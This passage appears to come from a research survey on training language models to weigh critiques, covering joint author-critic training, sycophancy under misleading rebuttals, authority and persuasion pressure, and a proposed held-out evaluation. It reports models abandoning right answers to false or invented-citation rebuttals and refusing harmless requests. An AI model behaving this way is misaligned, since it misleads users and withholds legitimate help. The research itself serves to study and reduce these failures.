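Training only the author and training only the critic gave similar overall scores, but the trained critic was better at preventing unsafe responses, while the trained author refused fewer harmless requests. Training both gave the best result on each measure. The author-only version had no critic in the test, so the table doesn't show how well a trained author would do with an untrained critic.

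Zhang and colleagues also gave the untrained author feedback based on the true label, using a standard sentence that told it to avoid unsafe content or needless refusal. This raised the overall score to only about 88, one point higher than with the untrained critic. The author still refused 16.6% of harmless requests, so even feedback that is always correct may not produce the right revision. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the author needs reasons before it will answer a request that looks risky.

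### An author that practises on false alarms

Oddly, WaltzRL's second stage gives the critic no incentive to avoid false alarms, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. When the critic wrongly flags a good response, the improvement reward is multiplied by zero because the label is wrong. The critic therefore receives the same reward as if it had correctly approved the response, even if the author then spoils it.

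This may have made the critic more likely to intervene. On harmless but sensitive requests from OR-Bench, it gave feedback 29.9% of the time after the first stage and 43.1% after the second. By then its labels were right only 60.6% of the time, but the author refused 9.9% of the requests in its final responses. The author had probably learned to respond well despite many false alarms.

The author in WaltzRL may have learned to judge feedback, because its reward depends on its final response whether or not the critique was valid. An imperfect critic can give the author practice in rejecting bad advice. But WaltzRL doesn't report how often the author accepted valid and invalid feedback, so the author could instead have learned to answer well regardless of what the critic wrote.

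### Keeping the critic up to date

A critic can become less useful as its author improves. Early in training, an author might leave out a necessary subtraction. Later, its remaining mistakes may be subtler, and a critic that keeps suggesting subtraction is little help. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frozen critic's feedback became less useful in this way.

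Their method, ECHO, updates both models at every step. The author attempts a task and receives a score s₀ between 0 and 1. The critic sees the attempt and the score and writes several critiques. The author then makes a new attempt after each, with a new score s₁. GRPO compares these attempts to train the author, and compares the critiques to train the critic, whose reward is:

critic's reward = ln[(1 − s₀ + η)/(1 − s₁ + η)]

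Here η is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The logarithm gives extra weight to gains when the score is already high. With η = 0.05, an improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.41. Li and colleagues want the critic to keep looking for small flaws in attempts that are already good.

The formula has less effect than it seems to, because GRPO compares critiques that share the same s₀, so s₀ cancels out, as the earlier pass rate does in COBALT. The logarithm still affects how much more reward a revised score of 0.95 earns than one of 0.90. If a task scores attempts only as 0 or 1, dividing by the spread of the rewards removes this effect too.

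ECHO raised Qwen3-4B's average score over four sets of tasks to 77.9, compared with 70.6 for ordinary GRPO. The largest gain was on questions that required repeated searching, where the score rose from 33.3 to 47.3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rose from 74.1 to 79.0. These comparisons show that the whole method helps, but they don't separate the benefit of an up-to-date critic from the benefit of having a critic at all.

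*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* applies joint training to open-ended writing by alternating updates to the critic and the author. Its strict credit rule excludes lucky repairs, and it also gives the critic no credit for a true critique that the author ignores. The rule therefore encourages the critic to learn which true criticisms this particular author will act on.

### Learning to judge or learning to suit a partner

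Adapting to a partner can be useful. In CADDIE's tests on web research, the small Qwen3-4B tended to stop searching too early and gained most from advice about what to look for next. The larger Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had enough evidence, and gained most from advice to answer. The comparisons covered only runs in which the author model itself requested help, but they suggest that the best critique depends on the author model's habits as well as its answer.

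Swapping partners can show how much of a pair's success depends on this kind of fit. Polezhaev and colleagues did this on a small scale. They first trained the Qwen3-4B author to answer MuSiQue questions without a critic, then froze it and trained a new critic to help it. They also paired the frozen author with the older critic, which had trained with the original author.

| Critic for the trained author | Supplied passages | Wikipedia |
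|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 19.7% |
| Trained with the original author | 51.7% | 24.4% |
| Trained with the trained author | 63.6% | 23.4% |

With supplied passages, the older critic added 25 points for the original author but only two for the trained one, probably because much of its advice had corrected weaknesses that the trained author no longer had. The new critic added nearly 14 points. But on Wikipedia, the new critic did no better than the old one. It had trained only with supplied passages, so its skill was partly specific to that setting.

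The older critic's advice helped Kimi K3 and other authors that had never seen it before, which rules out the most extreme explanation, that the critic had learned a private code only its partner could follow. But this is evidence only about the critic, because CADDIE never trained an author to evaluate critiques, and the author that learned to answer MuSiQue questions did so without a critic.

An author trained jointly with a critic could learn habits that work only with that critic. Suppose the critic writes "recheck this step" when it has found a real error and "you might consider" when it is guessing. The author could learn to obey the first phrase and ignore the second without checking either claim. The pair would do well together, but anyone else who wrote "recheck this step" could easily mislead the author.

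Training the critic successfully can create the same problem. As the critic learns to raise fewer false alarms, the author sees fewer critiques worth rejecting, and accepting every critique becomes the easiest way to earn the reward. Training then approaches the conditions of RL2F, in which every hint follows a wrong answer. In the worked example, rejecting a tenth of the true alarms is worthwhile when the critic flags 10% of right answers, but it only lowers the author's score once the critic stops raising false alarms.

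To test for this, researchers could pair the author with critics from other training runs and from earlier stages of its own run, then measure how often it accepts valid and invalid critiques from each. An author that has learned to check claims should still accept valid critiques more often than invalid ones when the critic is unfamiliar. If it accepts both equally often, its apparent judgement depended on the critic it trained with. WaltzRL's overall score of 94.3 comes from an author and a critic that trained together, so we can't tell from that score whether the author learned to check claims or came to depend on its critic.

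## Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar critiques

An unfamiliar critic is only one of the changes a trained author may face in use. Suppose one critic model commented once on each maths problem during training, in sentences like "You forgot to subtract the 20 pens." The author might later face any of the changes below.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Wording | "Shouldn't the pens he handed out come off the total?" |
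| Source | A user who claims to teach maths |
| Strength of the argument | A page of confident arithmetic with one false step |
| Task | A comment on a computer program |
| Number of rounds | The same objection five times in a row |

If only the wording of a critique changes, the author only has to recognise a familiar claim. A longer argument gives it more steps to check, and a new task may require knowledge it doesn't have. A new source of critiques may be right more or less often than the critic used in training. If extra rounds add no evidence, the author should reach the same verdict each time.

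### A shortcut that passes some tests

An author can handle one of these changes with a shortcut that fails under another. Suppose the critic in training was polite in 90% of its valid critiques and 10% of its invalid ones. An author that accepts every polite critique and rejects every rude one gets a d′ of about 2.6 without checking a single claim. It does just as well on new problems, or even on computer programs, as long as the critic has the same habits. But with critics who are polite half the time whether or not they are right, it accepts half of the valid critiques and half of the invalid ones, so its d′ falls to zero.

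Some training could teach the opposite shortcut. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes fine-tuning that teaches models to name the persuasion tactic in a message, such as polite framing, appeals to authority or manipulation with statistics. Naming these tactics may help a model resist manipulation, but true critiques are often polite and full of statistics too. If the training examples used polite framing only for false claims, the model could learn to distrust polite critics.

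Models without such training also respond differently to different forms of pressure. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) compares several models that answer questions about medical images. Models that gave in more to emotional pressure also tended to give in more to an expert's rebuke (correlation 0.74). But models that gave in more to authority tended to give in less to a form of pressure called mimicry (−0.51).

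The effect of a source can also depend on the number of rounds. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five models that handle images and text against five kinds of pressure. An appeal to authority swayed their reasoning more than an appeal to what other people think when each was made in a single message, but the order reversed under repeated pressure. In a single message, a bare statement of the wrong answer had more effect than either appeal, so a more elaborate critique isn't always harder to resist.

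### Persuasion-Balanced Training on new questions

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained their models on arguments over trivia, then tested them on FARM, a set of questions on which an adversary argues for a wrong answer over several rounds. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the misinformation. The four middle columns are FARM's question sets.

| Model and training | NQ1 | NQ2 | BoolQ | TruthfulQA | Average |
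|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 76.0 | 56.9 | 72.0 | 38.5 | 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resist-only | 22.5 | 9.2 | 26.5 | 2.4 | 15.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 9.6 | 16.1 | 37.5 | 27.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 73.7 | 46.1 | 64.8 | 32.8 | 54.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 32.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 | 44.8 | 38.4 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 51.1 | 52.0 | 41.8 | 31.1 | 44.0 |
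| Mistral-7B, balanced | 24.4 | 49.0 | 38.6 | 55.2 | 41.8 |

Balanced training cut the 70B model's average on FARM from 60.8% to 22.7%. The questions were new to the model, but it had already trained on logical arguments, the kind FARM's adversary used in this test. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had taken the persuasion strategies for their training arguments, including logic, from the study that created FARM.

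The smaller models gained less. Mistral-7B's average barely changed, and on TruthfulQA both small models adopted misinformation more often after training than before. This may be because TruthfulQA is built around popular misconceptions. The trained 8B model mostly chose whichever answer it found more plausible, and a misconception can seem more plausible than the truth. The 8B model's results varied widely between training runs, though, so its decline is less certain than Mistral's.

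FARM contains only false claims, so a model can score well on it by always resisting. The 70B model trained only to resist had the best average, 15.1%, even though it had rejected most valid corrections in the trivia arguments.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also asked 1,000 trivia questions and replied to every answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced model's went from 73.2% to 73.4%. The objection was valid for the roughly 27% of answers that were wrong, but the balanced model would have stayed at 73.2% if it had ignored every objection. This test therefore mainly rewards resistance too. The balanced 8B model also held fairly steady after the challenge, but training had lowered the accuracy of its first answers from 61.6% to 54.7%.

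A test with teams is more informative, because each model reads both right and wrong claims. A 70B model and an untrained 8B model answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of common-sense reasoning, and then discussed them. The table gives the two models' average final accuracy.

| 70B model | 8B model speaks first | 70B model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 78.5% | 73.2% |
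| Balanced | 77.7% | 78.5% |

Training reduced the effect of speaking order from 5.3 points to 0.8. All of the benefit came when the 70B model spoke first, which also made it the first to respond to its partner's answer. The task was new, but the partner was Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that had produced the training arguments. The result is therefore good evidence that the skill transfers to a new task, but not that it transfers to arguments from an unfamiliar model.

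### Kinds of appeal left out of training

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) comes closer to testing an unfamiliar style. It trains a small add-on to the attention mechanism, which controls how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. The training used two of three kinds of misleading appeal (credibility, emotion and logic), and the third was kept out of both the training and the choice of the final version. Across 12 combinations of model and unseen appeal, accuracy under that appeal rose by 8.5 to 45.2 points. The add-ons also preserved 89.3% to 97.9% of the decisions the models made without persuasion.

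*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) tests a larger change in the form of the pressure. In training, an explicit statement of authority came before the question. The trained models were less sycophantic when faced with hints at a wrong answer, follow-up doubts or flattery. They also did better when the authority was part of a story, as in "My doctor told me X, is she right?" The improvement appeared with all five base models.

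These results suggest that resistance carries over fairly well to new forms of pressure. But both tests measure only resistance, which a general reluctance to change answers would also produce. For example, one of the measures in *Pressure, What Pressure?* is the share of questions on which the model maintains its position.

### From bare denial to invented citation

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models with valid and invalid rebuttals in several forms. The models were tested on 500 maths problems and 500 medical questions at successive stages of ordinary training, which did not specifically teach them to judge critiques. GPT-5.5 argued for a wrong answer if a model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong.

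Each rebuttal came in four forms. The simplest denied the answer and stated another. The others added a claim of expertise, a short justification, or an invented study with an author, title and abstract. GPT-5.5 made up the support for both right and wrong answers, so the model had to judge rebuttals using its own knowledge of the question rather than their form or whether their citations were real.

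The table gives the percentages of right answers that became wrong and of wrong answers that became right, and the d′ calculated from them. "Instruction" means supervised fine-tuning and "preference" means preference optimisation. SmolLM3's final version merges two earlier ones, while the other two families went through reinforcement learning.

| Model and stage | Maths, spoiled | Maths, fixed | Maths, d′ | Medical, spoiled | Medical, fixed | Medical, d′ |
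|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, instruction | 37.0 | 47.9 | 0.3 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 0.0 |
| SmolLM3 3B, preference | 30.7 | 40.5 | 0.3 | 83.5 | 82.1 | −0.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B, final | 25.2 | 48.9 | 0.6 | 80.2 | 85.9 | 0.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, instruction | 46.9 | 38.1 | −0.2 | 86.7 | 85.3 | −0.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B, preference | 53.5 | 40.4 | −0.3 | 82.2 | 77.0 | −0.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final | 60.6 | 37.8 | −0.6 | 81.6 | 80.0 | −0.1 |
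| Tülu 3 8B, instruction | 27.6 | 43.3 | 0.4 | 79.6 | 84.7 | 0.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference | 23.0 | 73.5 | 1.4 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 0.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 24.6 | 62.3 | 1.0 | 71.9 | 84.5 | 0.4 |

The models accepted most medical rebuttals, whether right or wrong. In maths, Tülu 3 distinguished right rebuttals from wrong ones reasonably well, but OLMo 3 could not distinguish them at all. A model that judges critiques well in one subject may therefore judge them poorly in another, perhaps because it can't check the claims there.

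Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place before preference optimisation. Over three benchmarks, the instruction-tuned models scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as their preference-trained versions. But the paper's main measure for rebuttals counts only spoiled answers (right ones changed to wrong), so it misses the largest change in the table. Preference optimisation lowered Tülu 3's share of spoiled maths answers by less than five points but raised its share of fixed ones (wrong changed to right) by 30 points.

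Combining subjects can also make discrimination look better than it is. On the pooled questions, the final SmolLM3 changed 42.6% of right answers to wrong ones and fixed 79.0% of wrong answers, giving a d′ of about 1.0, higher than in either subject alone. Most of its right answers were in maths, where it seldom yielded to critiques, and most of its wrong ones were in medicine, where it usually did. The pooled d′ partly reflects this difference between subjects.

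The published rates also combine the four forms of rebuttal, so they do not show whether an invented citation sways these models more than a bare denial does, or whether either form makes valid rebuttals harder to recognise.

### Rewards for following a source

How a model treats a new source may depend on what its training rewarded. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a small model trained from scratch on 800 artificial questions, each with four possible answers. Some questions came with a hint from either a strong source, which was right about 47.5% of the time, or a weak one, which was right 25% of the time, no better than chance.

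The model first learned to treat the sources accordingly. A hint from the strong source raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 1, and a hint from the weak one left them about the same. Guo and colleagues then rewarded the model equally for following either source, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour:

increase in log-odds for the suggested answer = reward/penalty weight = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67

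This change earns the highest score for a given hinted question. For example, it would raise an answer's probability from 25% to 64%. The increase is the same for both sources, so the model would still trust the strong source more, but it would also follow a source that provides no information. In signal detection terms, the reward lowers the threshold for accepting hints without improving discrimination between sources. The trained model did come to follow the weak source substantially, and the strong source even more.

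The experiment rewards obedience directly, which few trainers would do on purpose. But an outcome reward can have much the same effect if every critic in training is reliable, as RL2F's teacher is in its verdicts.

Guo and colleagues also tested existing language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, giving them hints such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)." Two of the models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, also received hints from a predictor with a stated accuracy. A predictor that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions is no better than chance, so by Bayes' rule its hint should not change the log-odds for the suggested answer. Those log-odds rose by an average of 2.7 for Qwen and 1.6 for Gemma. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.9, but increased it by only 1.5 for Qwen and 0.4 for Gemma.

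| Source of the hint | Qwen, average shift | Gemma, average shift |
|---|---|---|
| A professor | +3.9 | +3.4 |
| The user's dog | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| A malicious actor trying to mislead the model | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| A professor who thinks the answer is not X | −3.1 | −1.5 |

The models ranked the sources sensibly but gave all of them too much weight. They could also move away from an answer when a professor rejected it, so they weren't just choosing whichever option the hint mentioned. These hints came with the question. Larger models may handle them better.

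In the three models tested, the shift caused by a friend's hint correlated across questions with the shift caused by the dog's hint at 0.78 to 0.89. Correlations between the malicious actor and the ordinary sources were only 0.33 to 0.55. Training on hints from dogs and testing on hints from friends would therefore be an easy test, and success would be weak evidence that the skill carries over to hostile sources.

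An author's success with unfamiliar critics is also a separate matter from the success of CADDIE's critics with unfamiliar authors.

### New tasks with helpful feedback

So far, the skill has carried over most clearly to new tasks where the feedback is still meant to help. Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash with RL2F only on maths, then tested it on three other tasks where a teacher again gave hints.

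| Task | Untrained | Single-turn training | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

The skill extends beyond maths, although Linguini accounts for two-thirds of the total gain. Single-turn reinforcement learning on maths produced almost no transfer.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested ten tasks without a teacher, including poker, Wordle and a maze. RL2F beat both other versions of the model on seven. Its largest gains over the untrained model were 19 points on Only Connect Wall, a word-grouping puzzle, and 12.5 on the maze, but its code editing score fell from 21.3% to 18.7%. Since most scores rose without a teacher, RL2F probably teaches something more general about adjusting over a long interaction, which may also explain part of the improvement with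 a teacher.

In one version of RL2F, Klissarov and colleagues also changed the critic. They trained a model to predict the teacher's comments as well as to answer, then had it criticise its own attempts without seeing the solution. The model improved more this way than with a teacher that knew the answer. The result is promising because this critic, unlike the one in training, could be wrong. But the model may have improved because it became a better critic, a better judge of critiques, or both.

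Bezalel, Orgad and Globerson (2025), in *Teaching Models to Improve on Tape*, tested transfer between guided-writing tasks. In one task, the model must complete a sentence in exactly four words, ending with "first". A program or a text classifier scores each attempt and describes what is wrong. Their method, CORGI, uses reinforcement learning over up to four attempts and rewards the best score.

The researchers trained models on five tasks and kept four others for testing. One new task is to make a word from given letters, and another is to group students by whom they want to work with. Each new task had its own critic. The table gives the percentage of outputs that met every requirement. "No feedback" means training by reinforcement learning on single attempts, though all the models received feedback in the test.

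| Model and training | Practised tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 68.8 | 55.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, five tasks, no feedback | 70.7 | 52.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, CORGI on one task | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, CORGI on five tasks | 74.6 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, five tasks, no feedback | 87.3 | 84.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, CORGI on one task | 92.8 | 84.0 |
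| Llama 3 8B, CORGI on five tasks | 90.8 | 85.2 |

The gain on new tasks was three points for Llama 2 and only one for Llama 3. It also depended on the variety of training tasks, since models trained on a single task did slightly worse on new tasks than the untrained models. FlipFlop reports a similar pattern, in which models needed three training tasks before they improved on unfamiliar ones.

Bezalel and colleagues also checked whether CORGI used the content of the feedback. On one of the tasks it had practised, they replaced the detailed comments with "Your output is incorrect. Please try again." in both training and testing. The model did considerably worse, so the details helped, but it still did better than an untrained model that received the same message.

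RL2F's teacher and CORGI's critics comment only when an attempt falls short, so neither method requires the revising model to reject a critique. CORGI also returns the attempt with the highest score, so following a bad comment only uses up an attempt. Under these conditions, models in KAIROS that were trained only on their mistakes became much easier for unreliable peers to mislead.

Unfamiliar answers can also cause problems. Kumar and colleagues' model learned to correct a fixed set of mistakes but became worse at correcting its own. A new task can therefore be difficult just because the answers contain different kinds of mistakes.

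### More rounds

CORGI was trained with at most four attempts per problem, but the tests allowed 10 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3. Its lead over the other models grew with the number of attempts, so the skill seems to extend to conversations longer than those in training when the feedback is reliable. However, the test counts the best attempt, so extra attempts can never lower the score.

Extra rounds are more dangerous when the critic is misleading. An author that keeps 90% of its right answers in each round would keep 73% after three rounds and 35% after ten, if its chance of giving in stayed the same. That chance may well fall, since an author that keeps an answer after one objection is probably less likely than average to abandon it after the next. Even so, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o, the best of nine models, kept the right answer in 27.3% of cases on MMLU-Pro after three misleading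 appeals. An author that passes a test with one objection could still fail if the critic persists.

### A test with unseen styles

No published study appears to have trained a model on some styles of critique and then tested it on valid and invalid critiques in unseen styles. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* includes unseen styles, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* includes both valid and invalid rebuttals, so a suitable test would combine these two features.

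The styles should differ enough that success on one isn't almost guaranteed by success on another. A reasonable set would be:

- bare denials with no reason
- claims of expertise
- polite questions
- step-by-step arguments
- arguments that cite studies
- comments written by people

Researchers would train on five of the six critique styles and test on the sixth, repeating this until each style has been held out once. They should also avoid using the held-out style to choose the final model. To measure the effect of other changes, they would vary the critic model, the task and the number of rounds one at a time before combining them, because otherwise a poor result would have several possible causes.

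Every style should contain equal numbers of valid and invalid critiques, similar in length and politeness, so that the model can't infer validity from style. The critiques should respond to both right and wrong answers. Some should approve the answer, including when it is wrong, and others should reject a wrong answer for a false reason. Where possible, the same critique should appear with a right answer and a wrong one, as in the pens problem. Other pairs of critiques should propose the same change, one with a sound argument and one with an unsound argument.

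The main measures should be the acceptance rates for valid and invalid critiques, with d′ and the criterion c calculated separately for each style and task. The keep and fix rates are also needed, because an author can correctly accept a critique and still fail to repair its answer. The table uses invented figures to show why resistance alone isn't enough.

| Author and style | Valid critiques accepted | Invalid critiques accepted | d′ | c |
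|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, any style | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Trained, practised styles | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Trained, unseen style, if judgement carries over | 75% | 25% | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Trained, unseen style, if only reluctance carries over | 45% | 24% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The last two authors accept almost the same share of invalid critiques, so they would score nearly the same on a test with only misleading critics. They differ in how often they accept valid critiques.

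The comparison should include the untrained author, an author trained only to resist, and one trained on all six styles, which would show how much better the author could do with practice in the unseen style. Each author should also do a plain retry. The comparison should use only questions on which the authors hold their first answers about equally firmly, as Yao and colleagues did.

The test would also need to be fairly large. With 400 valid and 400 invalid critiques in each style, the 95% margin of error on a difference in d′ between two styles is about 0.27 at the acceptance rates in the table, assuming the critiques are independent. That is just small enough to detect the drop from 1.7 to 1.3. The test would also need several training runs, since some of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' models varied by more than ten points between runs.
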